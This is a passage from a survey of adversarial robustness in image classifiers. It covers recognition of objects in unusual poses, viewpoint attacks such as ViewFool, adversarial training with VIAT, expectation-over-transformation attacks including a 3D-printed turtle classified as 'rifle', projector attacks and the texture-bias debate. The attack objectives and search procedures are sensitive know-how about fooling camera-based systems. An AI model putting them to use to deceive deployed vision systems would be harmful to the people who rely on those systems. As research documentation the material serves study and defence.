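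Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, kept the size of the object fixed. They rendered 17 objects, each turned about one axis at a time, and compared the accuracy of 38 networks on unusual poses with their accuracy on poses within 10 degrees of upright. Accuracy was on average 29.5 percentage points lower on unusual poses, with drops ranging from 14.5 points for the best network to 45.5 for the worst. This loss is serious but far from the 97% failure rate in the 2018 study, though the comparison is loose because the objects and most of the networks differ. The networks did worst at 90 degrees, and turns that brought new surfaces into view were only slightly harder than turns within the plane of the picture.

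When Abbas and Deny turned the objects about all three axes and also changed their size, the drop in accuracy grew to between 24.5 and 78.2 points, and the best network fell to 75%. For most networks, multiplying the accuracy on turned objects by the accuracy on resized ones predicted the combined accuracy well. For example, a network that is right on 80% of turned objects and 70% of resized ones would be right on about 56% of objects that are both. This suggests that Alcorn and colleagues' wide range of sizes and free rotation each contributed to the very low score.

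### How people do on unusual poses

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested people and classifiers on the same pictures. The pictures showed 51 objects without a background. Each object appeared upright and in a turned pose that EfficientNet, the best network in Abbas and Deny's study, had labelled correctly. All but six also appeared in a turned pose that EfficientNet had got wrong. It had labelled those six correctly in all 180 random turns, which left 147 pictures. The 24 participants, all students in Finland, chose between the correct label and a wrong one based on EfficientNet's guesses, so guessing at random would give 50%.

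With unlimited time, people labelled 98.9% of the turned objects correctly, about the same as for upright ones. Five strong image classifiers scored 99.6% on upright objects and 67.1% on turned ones. In a two-way choice, a viewer who knew the answer about a third of the time and guessed otherwise would also score about 67%. The classifiers scored between 91% and 100% on objects within 10 degrees of upright, so neither small turns nor the artificial look of the renderings explains the drop.

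People needed time to do this well. When the picture appeared for 40 milliseconds, followed by a flickering pattern, they scored 69.8% on the turned objects, close to the classifiers' score. At 150 milliseconds they scored 88.4%. With no time limit, they took two seconds on average. People given little time made different mistakes from the networks. All five networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, probably because of its thin legs, while people mostly got it right. People given little time struggled with a jellyfish that looked like a lampshade, but the networks recognised it from fine details.

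Ollikka and colleagues also tested models that take both pictures and text, all of them from 2024 or earlier:

| Viewer | Turned objects labelled correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 97.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96.6 |
| GPT-4o | 84.8 |
| SigLIP | 84.0 |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 79.7 |
| Best pure image classifier (SWAG) | 70.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.5 |
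| Claude 3 Opus | 45.8 |

The two Gemini models nearly matched people, while the others lost a good deal of accuracy. Answers outside the two choices counted as wrong, which can push a model's score below 50%. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that models that receive the two labels with the picture may be able to reconsider the picture in light of each label, as a person can. An ordinary classifier processes the picture the same way whichever two labels are offered.

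These results are the best evidence that people recognise objects in odd poses, but the conditions were favourable. The objects were large and stood alone on a plain background, and participants only had to choose between two names, one of them correct. The participants had also seen each picture briefly before the test with unlimited viewing time. People asked to name a distant or cropped object without hints would probably do worse. Abbas and Deny give the example of a hammerhead shark in poses that hide the shape of its head, which their best network mistook for another kind of shark, as a person certainly would too.

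### Finding bad camera positions around a real object

Alcorn and colleagues needed a ready-made 3D model of each object, whereas *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) starts from ordinary photographs. It trains a neural radiance field on about 100 pictures of an object taken from different sides. This is a small network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. To compute one pixel of a new view, the program follows a line from the camera through the scene and blends the colours along it, giving more weight to dense points that nothing in front hides. The program can then draw the object from positions where nobody took a photograph.

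The attack moves the camera with six parameters, three rotations and three shifts. It does not look for one bad position but for a whole distribution p of them, because a person with a camera can't hit an exact position, and because an error at a single point might come from a flaw in the reconstruction. ViewFool maximises

E over v drawn from p of L( f(render(v)), y ) + λ · H(p),

where y is the object's true label, L is the classifier's loss and H(p) is the entropy, which grows as the distribution spreads out. Without the entropy term, the best distribution would shrink to a single point. With λ = 0.01, the bad positions for a ResNet-50 spread over a standard deviation of about 22 degrees of yaw, compared with about 5 degrees when λ was zero.

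Computing gradients through the rendering of a 400 × 400 picture would take more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory. ViewFool therefore draws 50 camera positions from the current distribution, measures the loss at each and shifts the distribution towards the positions with the highest loss. It needs only the classifier's outputs, so a black-box attacker can use it.

Dong and colleagues limited the camera so that people could recognise the pictures. The camera starts four units from the object and can shift by at most one unit along one axis and half a unit along the other two, which rules out the tiny renderings that complicate Alcorn and colleagues' result. However, this limit does not guarantee that each picture still matches its label. The next table gives percentage error rates for 100 synthetic objects. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a newer design than the ResNet.

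| Camera position | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary views used for the reconstruction | 19 | 21 |
| Random positions within the limits | 54 | 48 |
| Positions drawn from ViewFool's distribution | 89 | 82 |
| Centre of that distribution | 98 | 92 |
| Same centre, picture of the original object | 91 | 88 |

To check that the errors do not come from the reconstruction, the last row shows pictures of the original object at the same position. These pictures still fooled the classifiers in most cases.

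Dong and colleagues also photographed eight real objects with a phone, predicted camera positions that would fool a ResNet-50, and filmed each object from around those positions. Between 81% and 100% of the video frames fooled the classifier for seven of the objects, including a shoe, a pineapple and a school bus. No frames of the eighth object, an orange, fooled it. Like Alcorn and colleagues' footballs, an orange looks nearly the same from every side, so changing the viewpoint does little to help an attacker.

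Viewpoints that ViewFool found against the ResNet-50 also fooled nine other networks between 60% and 90% of the time. Dong and colleagues turned the pictures into a test set, ImageNet-V, with 100 adversarial views of each of 100 objects. Of the 40 classifiers they tested, most were right on 70% to 80% of natural views, but none reached 50% on ImageNet-V.

### Training on bad viewpoints

Alcorn and colleagues tried to defend AlexNet by adding fooling poses of their 30 objects to its training pictures. Its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%, but it still got 89.2% wrong on seven new objects from the same classes. It may have learned to recognise those 30 models, or to treat the plain grey background as a clue. They suspected that the network would need training on many more objects.

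Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, built a larger collection of 1,000 synthetic objects, ten in each of 100 ImageNet classes, and used nine from each class for training. Their method, VIAT, is adversarial training that changes the viewpoint instead of perturbing pixels. The viewpoints that cause high loss lie in several separate regions, which a single Gaussian cannot cover, so VIAT's search method, GMVFool, fits a mixture of 15 Gaussians to each object.

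Repeating the full search for every object at every stage would take too long, so VIAT uses two shortcuts:

- It searches all the objects once at the start. In each later pass through the data, it updates the bad viewpoints for only one object per class.
- Objects of the same class tend to have similar bad viewpoints, so half of the time it draws an object's camera positions from the whole class's pool. This also keeps the training views varied.

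The network then trains on a mixture of one bad view to 32 ordinary photographs. Accuracy on the held-out objects, in per cent:

| Training | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, bad views | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, bad views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 85.6 | 9.0 | 92.9 | 29.1 |
| Plus random viewpoints | 85.8 | 33.5 | 92.8 | 67.3 |
| Plus worst-case viewpoints (VIAT) | 85.7 | 59.6 | 92.6 | 83.1 |

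Unlike Alcorn and colleagues' attempt, this defence carried over to new objects, and it barely reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs. However, the new objects were synthetic and came from the same renderer. The gains were much smaller on photographs of real objects. The ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 35.9% to 37.4% on ObjectNet, which contains everyday objects in uncommon poses, and from 64.7% to 66.0% on CO3D, a collection of videos that people filmed while walking around objects. Much of what the network learned may therefore apply only to rendered objects.

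Ruan and colleagues also reported that a VIAT-trained ViT-B/16 reached 75.5% accuracy on ImageNet-V+, a larger set of bad views, while the best of 40 ordinary classifiers reached 29.4%. Like the training collection, ImageNet-V+ has 1,000 synthetic objects in 100 classes. If they are the same objects, the comparison overstates VIAT's advantage.

*Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), an extended version, adds a certificate called ViewRS. It applies randomised smoothing to the camera's position instead of the pixels, so the proof covers viewpoints within a certain distance of the starting one. The paper also reports that models trained on pictures and captions together, including CLIP and BLIP, did poorly on the bad viewpoints despite their reputation for robustness.

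### An attack or only unfamiliar data?

Alcorn and colleagues call their fooling poses "out-of-distribution", meaning that they differ from the pictures the classifier trained on. They searched ImageNet's roughly 1,300 training photographs per class for close matches to fooling poses of a phone, a school bus and a garbage truck, and found nothing similar. Photographers usually show objects from a few conventional sides. By this account, a strange pose is simply missing from the training data, and calling it an attack is misleading. Nobody alters the object or the picture, and a bus can end up on its side after an accident without anyone intending to fool a classifier.

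The failures are also common enough to happen without an attacker. In Dong and colleagues' test, a ResNet-50 failed more than half of the time when the camera position was random. Ollikka and colleagues call their own choice of pictures "hardly adversarial" because EfficientNet fails on about 14.5% of random poses. More training data also helps. Abbas and Deny's best network had trained on 300 million images, and networks trained only on ImageNet clustered near the bottom of the ranking.

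The reason to call it an attack is that the worst poses do much more harm than random ones. The ResNet-50's error rate was 54% at random positions and 98% at the centre of ViewFool's distribution, whereas the two rates would be close if strange viewpoints were only unfamiliar data. Adding random viewpoints to the training data, the standard remedy for a gap in the data, raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on bad views to 33.5%, while adding the worst ones raised it to 59.6%. Most of this weakness would not show up in an average over naturally occurring views. On CO3D, Abbas and Deny's networks lost only 5.2 points on average compared with conventional photographs of the same classes.

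Song and colleagues' definition of an adversarial example covers some viewpoint changes that Gilmer and colleagues' does not. If a classifier mislabels a photograph of an overturned van, Song and colleagues include the photograph in their set A_u whether the van crashed or someone tipped it over to fool the camera. Gilmer and colleagues would count it only in the second case. The extended VIAT paper takes a middle position and calls such failures "natural adversarial samples", in contrast to pixel noise, which hardly ever occurs outside a laboratory.

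Whether it is more useful to test a classifier on typical views or on the worst view depends on who controls the pose. For a car in ordinary traffic, random or naturally collected views are the right test, because they show how often strange views occur and how well the classifier handles them. If someone wants to deceive a camera, the worst view they can arrange matters more. They don't need to touch the camera, because turning the object has nearly the same effect as moving the camera, apart from the lighting and background.

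Even in that second case, the classifier's errors count against it only where people would do better. All of these experiments score the classifier against the three-dimensional model's label, which stays the same from every side. But a person who sees only the picture may not agree with that label when the pose hides the part that identifies the object. A search for the worst view will tend to find such poses if the camera limits allow them, and the classifier will then seem to fail on pictures that nobody could label.

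## Painting an object so that it fools the classifier from every side

An attacker who rotates an object needs only one view that the classifier gets wrong, but has to make sure the camera records that view. If the attacker repaints the object instead, a single paint job should fool the classifier from any side, so the attacker doesn't need to control the camera.

In both attacks, a program draws an object with surface colours x from a viewpoint v. The viewpoint attack keeps x fixed and searches over v. The surface attack changes x and averages over many viewpoints:

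maximise E over v of log P( y_t | render(x, v) ) over x,

where y_t is the wrong label that the attacker wants and P is the probability that the classifier gives to it. ViewFool also averages over viewpoints, but its search changes the distribution of viewpoints. Here the attacker fixes the distribution in advance, so that it covers the views a camera is likely to take.

### Expectation over transformation

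*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) introduced the standard method for this attack. Earlier attack images often stopped working after minor changes, such as a new camera angle, because attackers had optimised them for a single fixed view.

An ordinary targeted attack raises log P(y_t | x′) while keeping the image x′ within ε of the original x. In the physical world, the classifier instead receives t(x′), where t is a transformation that may rotate the image, dim it, add camera noise, or wrap it around an object and render the object from some angle. The attacker does not know which t will occur, so Athalye and colleagues choose a distribution T of plausible transformations and maximise the average of log P(y_t | t(x′)) over T.

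They treat the distance in the same way. If x is the colour pattern of an object, the distance between two patterns matters less than how different the two objects look to a camera. They therefore measure the expected distance E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ] between pictures taken under the same transformation. Finally, they replace the hard limit ε with a penalty of weight λ:

maximise over x′: E over t from T of [ log P(y_t | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ].

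LAB represents colours as numbers so that the straight-line distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to people. Athalye and colleagues call the whole method expectation over transformation (EOT). Some later papers use the name more narrowly. For example, *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) uses it for averaging over shifted, rotated and flipped copies of a finished picture, and calls averaging over three-dimensional poses MeshAdv.

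A toy case with four views shows the effect of the average, leaving out the penalty. The numbers are the probabilities of the target class:

| Surface | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 | View 4 | Mean probability | Mean log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.285 | −2.25 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.600 | −0.51 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.743 | −1.73 |

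Surface A is the kind of result a single-view attack produces, nearly perfect in view 1 and useless in the others. Surface B never reaches such a high probability, but it gives the target class 0.6 in every view, more than half, so that class always ranks first. Its mean log-probability is much higher than A's.

Surface C has a higher mean probability than B but a lower mean log-probability, because the logarithm falls without limit as a probability approaches zero. The search therefore concentrates on the worst views, sometimes too much. If the last view of C had a probability of 0.000001, the mean log-probability would drop to −3.46. That is below the −3.00 of a surface with 0.05 in every view, which would probably never produce the target label. Athalye and colleagues therefore use the log-probability only for the search, and judge the result by counting the views that receive the target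 label.

### The texture map as the variable

A three-dimensional model usually stores its surface colours in a texture map, a flat image that the renderer wraps around the shape. In EOT the texture map is x, and the shape does not change.

Drawing an object is complicated, but the dependence on the texture map is simple. Once the pose, the lighting and the background are fixed, each pixel of the picture is a weighted mixture of texture-map pixels plus a constant. The whole picture is therefore

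t(x) = Mx + b.

Each row of the matrix M corresponds to one pixel of the picture. If that pixel falls 0.3 of the way from one texture pixel to the next, its row contains the weights 0.7 and 0.3 and zeros elsewhere. If the pixel shows background, the row is all zeros and b supplies the colour.

If g is the gradient of log P(y_t | t(x)) with respect to the picture, the gradient with respect to the texture map is Mᵀg. The attacker can compute this without a differentiable renderer. Repainting an object, unlike changing its pose, never changes which triangle covers a pixel, so an ordinary renderer can work out the coverage first and return M and b.

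Parts of the surface that face away from the camera do not appear in the picture, and their gradient is zero. A single pose therefore gives no information about how to paint the far side. Each step of the search works as follows:

1. Draw new random poses, lighting conditions and backgrounds, and compute M and b for each.
2. Average the gradient over a batch of 40 pictures. Because computing new poses is slow, up to 32 of them may come from the previous batch, but at least eight must be new.
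3. Move the texture map in the direction that raises the objective, keeping every colour value between 0 and 1.

### Flat images and rendered objects

Athalye and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 with full access to its gradients and with target labels chosen at random. For flat images, they used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and allowed rotations of up to 22.5 degrees, rescaling, shifts, noise and small changes in brightness. They tested each attack image under 1,000 new random transformations. On average, the classifier gave 96.4% of the transformed copies the target label and 0.9% the correct label. It had correctly labelled 70% of the transformed copies of the original photographs.

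The three-dimensional experiment used ten models, including a turtle, a sofa, a taxi and a clownfish, with 20 target labels for each, making 200 painted objects. Each object was tested in 100 new random poses, in which it could face any direction, and the classifier chose the target label 83.4% of the time on average. The standard deviation was 21.7 points because a minority of the objects fooled it much less often than the rest.

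Inception-v3 correctly labelled these objects, in their original colours, in 68.8% of random poses. The same network's median for Alcorn and colleagues' objects was about 3%. Athalye and colleagues kept the camera between 2.5 and 3 units away, so the gap fits the suspicion that distance accounted for much of the low accuracy on Alcorn and colleagues' objects. The comparison is loose because Athalye and colleagues' ten models include an orange and a baseball, which look much the same from every side.

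EOT gives no guarantee for conditions outside the chosen distribution T, and a wider T requires a more visible change. The average LAB distance per pixel was about a hundred times larger for the rendered objects than for the flat images. If T is too wide, no attack can succeed, as when a transformation replaces every pixel with a random value. Within those limits, EOT also defeats defences that rotate, shift or otherwise randomise the input before classifying it, because the attacker can include the same random changes in T.

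### The printed turtle and baseball

Athalye and colleagues then made two of the objects with a commercial full-colour 3D printer. They widened the distribution to cover the effects of printing and photography. Brightness could halve or double, each colour channel could be up to 30% too strong or too weak, and the camera could add noise.

They printed a turtle with the target label "rifle" and a baseball with the target label "espresso", and took 100 photographs of each while walking around it and moving the camera up and down. Inception-v3's answers were:

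| Object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Prints with the original colours got the correct label in every photograph. When the target label didn't come first for an adversarial print, the classifier often chose a related one. The most common alternatives for the turtle were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", and the baseball was often labelled "coffee" or "bakery". The paint apparently pushed the classifier towards a whole group of related classes.

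Two examples are enough to prove that such objects can exist, but too few to tell how often the method works. Athalye and colleagues note that their photographs are not a random sample of views. They also reported no separate simulation results for these two objects, so it is unclear how much printing reduced the success rate.

### What printing and lighting cost

The clearest loss Athalye and colleagues describe is in colour. Even good colour 3D printers made significant colour errors, which varied from print to print. Including these errors in T kept the attack working, but the team expected that a more accurate printer, or a better model of the printer, would have let them change the surface less.

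Another approach limits the search to colours a printer can produce. A well-known version adds a penalty for any colour outside a reference palette. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) criticises using a fixed palette instead of measuring the actual printer. It studies vinyl decals for vehicle roofs seen from the air, and treats the printer's colour range as the most important limit.

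*Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World* (2023) offers a better measurement of the cost of printing, with a method called TT3D. It attacked two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and DenseNet-121, and printed ten objects against each. A person circled each object with a smartphone for about 20 seconds, which gave 200 frames, and repeated this in front of three backgrounds. Success means that the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label:

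| Picture source | ResNet-101 (%) | DenseNet-121 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Renderer used in the attack | 89.0 | 96.7 |
| Blender | 83.9 | 88.8 |
| MeshLab | 60.7 | 74.7 |
| Printed objects, lowest of three backgrounds | 76.5 | 79.3 |
| Printed objects, highest of three backgrounds | 91.6 | 84.5 |

Averaged over the backgrounds, printing lowered the attack's success rate by about 6 points for the first network and 14 for the second. The rendered figures cover 100 objects and the printed ones only ten per network, so part of the difference may come from the choice of objects. Switching to MeshLab, a different rendering program, lowered the success rate more than printing did. A loss of 28 points is large, though the paper describes its results as holding up well across renderers. An attack may therefore depend on details of how one program shades a surface.

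TT3D was designed mainly to improve transfer to other classifiers. Changing the surface colours directly gave 99.9% success on the attacked ResNet-101 but less than 9% on each of ten other networks. TT3D first reconstructs the object as a neural radiance field and then adjusts the internal values from which the field computes its colours. The resulting changes look more like real patterns than noise. Rendered objects made against ResNet-101 fooled the other ten networks between 52% and 89% of the time. For printed objects, the rates ranged from 21% to 90%, depending on the network and the background.

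*SABER* (2025) traces physical attacks from printed objects that fool classifiers to camouflage that hides vehicles from object detectors. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) names physical robustness and transfer as the two bottlenecks for such camouflage, and considers that renderers that model optics more closely have largely eased the robustness problem.

Two studies attacked robots that act on camera images. In simulation, *Tex3D* (2026) found that a flat printed patch made the robot fail every time under the original conditions, but 67% of the time when the camera angle changed and 63% when the object turned. Its own textures, which cover the object, were more robust to these changes. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) reports minimal loss when its textured object appeared in brighter or dimmer light. These results concern robot control, so they are limited evidence of success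 rates on classifiers, but they support painting the whole surface.

### Why the method still penalises visible change

If λ were zero, the search could cover the turtle with pictures of rifles. A person might then reasonably hesitate over the label, and "rifle" would no longer be a clear mistake. The penalty keeps the painted turtle close to the plain turtle seen from the same side, so the attacker can assume, as with a pixel limit, that the true label has not changed.

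The penalty is looser, though, because it sets no maximum. The attacker can accept more visible change in return for more success, and λ sets the trade-off. The penalty also averages over all views, so a conspicuous mark adds little to it if few views show the mark. TT3D includes a similar penalty, and raising its weight made the objects look more like the originals but lowered the success rate. EOT therefore connects the two kinds of attack. If T contains only the unmoved picture, EOT is nearly the standard attack with a soft limit, and as λ approaches zero it becomes unrestricted repainting.

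Athalye and colleagues say that some of their objects look identical to the originals and others have noticeable marks, but all remain recognisable. They did not test this with independent observers. The attack does not change an object's shape, so the claim is plausible for a turtle, but it is less certain for a baseball because many other things have the same shape.

In *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018) object that such attacks still rely on a variant of the pixel limit, because they let every point of the texture change independently of its neighbours. In a real scene, thousands of pixels change together when the sun moves. They propose limiting physical quantities instead, such as the strength of the light or the position of points on the surface.

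### Changing light and shape

An earlier test of this idea was Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*. They placed a differentiable renderer in front of two classifiers and attacked 233 pictures of synthetic objects by changing one physical property at a time. To compare these attacks with ordinary pixel attacks, they let no pixel value change by more than 18 of its 255 steps. The success rates, in per cent, were:

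| What the attacker changes | AlexNet | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Surface normals | 89.3 | 88.4 |
| Lighting | 29.6 | 14.2 |
| Material | 18.9 | 3.4 |
| Normals, lighting and material together | 94.4 | 94.9 |

A surface normal is the direction a point on a surface faces, and it determines how light or dark the point looks. The attack could change the normal separately for each pixel, which makes it almost as flexible as changing pixels directly. Lighting and material affect the whole object at once, so the search has far fewer ways to find a small change that works. The successful lighting attacks also altered the picture about five times as much as the pixel attacks did.

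Zeng and colleagues then used Blender, a more realistic renderer, and let the attack change only the lighting and the object's colour, position and rotation. Out of 102 pictures, the attack succeeded on 14 against AlexNet and 6 against ResNet-34, while pixel attacks succeeded on 99 and 102. Because the attack also had to keep each picture close to the original, these low rates do not show that classifiers tolerate large changes of light or pose. They do show that much of the success of pixel attacks depends on changes that no simple physical event would produce. Zeng and colleagues did not test their attacks on real objects.

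Liu and colleagues dropped the requirement that pixels stay close to their original values. They described the light falling on an object with 147 numbers that can represent only smooth variation, and let the attack change either those numbers or the object's shape, by moving points on its surface. The pictures stayed realistic even when some pixel values changed by about 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the light was much better than changing the shape at fooling a classifier from new views. The lighting attack succeeded on 64.2% of views overall when optimised over five views and 29.4% when optimised over one, compared with 3.6% and 0.6% for the shape attack. *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World* found similarly that changing only the shape, while keeping it natural, hardly ever produced the chosen label, but that adding small shape changes to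 a painted texture improved transfer.

Liu and colleagues also photographed oranges under 500 patterns of projected light. An ordinary network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, labelled 4.6% of the photographs of oranges correctly. Adding 100 rendered pictures with random lighting to its training raised this to 40.4%, and adding 100 with adversarial lighting instead raised it to 65.8%. The test used only one kind of object, so it is preliminary evidence that training on rendered attacks helps with real light.

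### Painting with a projector

A projector can change an object's appearance without paint or a printer. In *VIPA*, Han, Deng and Huang (2026) photograph a scene from 18 positions under several projected patterns and train a model to predict how the scene will look from any side under a new pattern. They then search for one faint pattern that fools three classifiers (Inception-v3, a vision transformer and the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt V2), averaging the loss over all 18 views.

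Across five real scenes, each viewed from 20 new camera positions, the projected pattern changed the label 74.9% of the time and produced a chosen label 32.0% of the time. In a second experiment on three other scenes, the pattern changed the label 51% of the time when the search used one view, 69% with five, 79% with nine and 91% with all 18. Averaging over views therefore helps a projected pattern, as it does a printed one.

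These figures need care because no person supplied the true labels. Instead, Han and colleagues used the label each classifier gave most often under plain grey light. A view counts as a success whenever the classifier gives it a different label, even if it would have done so without the attack. This is less of a problem for results with a chosen label, since a stray error would rarely match that label.

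The attack also depends on its surroundings in ways that paint does not. Dark surfaces absorb too much of the light, and leafy objects such as potted plants are hard to reconstruct. Preparing a pattern takes 45 minutes to an hour per scene. If the object then moves even slightly, the pattern no longer lines up with its surface, and Han and colleagues often had to start again. The printed turtle avoids this problem because its pattern moves with it.

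## Changing the texture and colour of a photograph

An attacker who has only a finished photograph cannot repaint the object or light it with a projector, but can still change the photograph's textures or colours. Texture and colour attacks leave outlines in place, on the assumption that people recognise most objects by their shape. Because these attacks do not limit how much each pixel can change, each needs another rule to keep the result looking like a real photograph.

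### Texture as a matrix

Image texture is a statistical property of a picture, unlike the texture map of a solid object. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines it as an image region whose statistics stay the same from place to place. For example, a picture filled with bottles is a texture because any part of it looks much like any other, whereas a single bottle is an object.

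The usual way to measure these statistics relies on a trained network. Each layer of a convolutional network turns a picture into a stack of channels, and each channel holds one number per position, which gives the strength of some pattern there, such as a vertical edge or a patch of orange. If fᵢ(p) is the value of channel i at position p, the layer's Gram matrix is

Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ fᵢ(p) · fⱼ(p).

An entry is large when its two patterns are strong in the same places. Take a layer with two channels and four positions:

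| Position | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Channel 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The entries are G₁₁ = 1 + 0 + 4 + 1 = 6, G₂₂ = 0 + 9 + 1 + 1 = 11 and G₁₂ = 0 + 0 + 2 + 1 = 3. If the positions are reordered as C, A, D, B, channel 1 becomes 2, 1, 1, 0 and channel 2 becomes 1, 0, 1, 3. Each sum contains the same four products in a different order, so the entries are still 6, 11 and 3. If channel 1 keeps its original order and only channel 2 changes, to 3, 0, 1, 1, G₁₂ rises to 6. The matrix therefore records which patterns occur together, but not where they occur.

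This holds exactly for the positions in a layer, but not for the pixels of a photograph. Each feature value depends on a patch of the photograph, so scrambling the pixels would change the features. The patches are larger in deeper layers, where they can contain an eye or the neck of a bottle, which most people would call shape.

A program transfers a texture by computing Gram matrices for two pictures and changing the pixels of one until its matrices resemble those of the other. Gatys and colleagues developed style transfer, which does this while keeping the picture's content, so a photograph can take on the brushwork of a painting.

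### Do classifiers rely on texture?

Gatys and colleagues found that a simple classifier given only Gram matrices recognised ImageNet objects almost as well as the full network. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks also depend on texture. They used style transfer to make 1,280 pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories.

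Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The networks' answers mostly matched the texture, with shape making up 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet. A cat with elephant skin that people still call a cat fits the strict sense of an unrestricted attack, although it looks artificial. Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of their pictures seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

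The preference for texture came largely from the training images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting, so that local texture no longer helped identify the object. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose shape over texture 81% of the time.

Later studies dispute what the conflict test measures. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, which strengthens the texture signal. They also point out that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape. Their own test removes one kind of information at a time. They smoothed away fine texture, or cut each picture into a grid of square pieces and shuffled them. The table gives the percentage of the original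 accuracy that remained:

| Viewer | Texture smoothed | 3 × 3 pieces shuffled | 6 × 6 pieces shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98 | 97 | 76 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80 | 83 | 28 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87 | 94 | 62 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 93 | 95 | 65 |
| Vision transformer | 92 | 93 | 64 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95 | 96 | 76 |

Shuffling the pieces leaves the texture almost intact, so it should barely reduce the accuracy of a classifier that uses only texture. But the basic ResNet-50 lost nearly three-quarters of its accuracy, which suggests that it depends on parts of objects larger than one piece. Shuffling also creates artificial seams, which Burgert and colleagues acknowledge may reduce accuracy for other reasons. After smoothing, this network lost 20% of its accuracy and people lost only 2%, so it relies on texture more than people do, even in this test.

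Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise the score itself, because a network that names the shape correctly in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% has the same shape share as one that manages 80% and 20%. When any ImageNet label was allowed, convolutional networks got the shape right in only 4% of the conflict pictures and the texture in 21%. Their new set presents clear shapes and clear textures in separate pictures. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old set and 0.49 on the new one, which is almost no preference. However, the new set tests each cue alone, and a network that recognises both may still follow the texture when they disagree.

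In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) generated sets of 16 square patches that can be rearranged, much like the positions in the Gram matrix example. A set might show a wolf in one order and an elephant in another, and a model gets credit only if it names both correctly. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 24%, while one of the same size trained on captioned pictures (SigLIP) scored 78%, although their ImageNet accuracy was almost equal. Training on repainted pictures raised a network's shape share in the conflict test but hardly changed its score on the patch test.

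Other recent work still finds the original gap between networks and people. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, report that current networks typically have a shape share of 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.96 for adults. They raised a ResNet-50's share to 0.90 by starting its training with blurred, pale, low-contrast pictures to imitate an infant's eyesight. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard networks mostly follow texture on a set of small conflict pictures, and that language guidance during training shifts them markedly towards shape.

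The label "texture bias" is therefore contested, but the findings of all these studies are consistent with a texture attack working. Many networks give more weight to local patterns than people do, whether or not those patterns count as pieces of shape. This difference from people is smaller in models that learned from captions.

### Transferring the texture of another class

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) turns texture transfer into a targeted attack called tAdv. For example, an attacker might want a classifier to label a photograph of a lighthouse beacon as "nautilus".

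1. **Choose a texture source.** A random picture works but leaves visible artefacts, and a random picture of a nautilus leaves fewer. The best choice is the nautilus picture whose network features are nearest to those of the beacon photograph. The two pictures already have similar statistics, so the attack needs to change less.

2. **Measure the difference in texture.** The attack runs both pictures through VGG-19, an older convolutional network, and compares Gram matrices. An ordinary Gram matrix multiplies channels from the same layer, while tAdv multiplies a channel from one layer by a channel from the next layer down:

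   Gᵢⱼ(m,n) = Σₚ fᵢᵐ(p) · U fⱼⁿ(p).

Here m and n are neighbouring layers, and U enlarges the coarser map of layer n to the size of layer m. Bhattad and colleagues found that these cross-layer matrices gave more natural pictures and made the amount of added texture easier to control. The texture loss L_t sums the squared differences between the entries of the two pictures' matrices, each divided by the standard deviation of the corresponding entries for the attacked photograph. This division is meant to keep the photograph from turning into a stylised painting.

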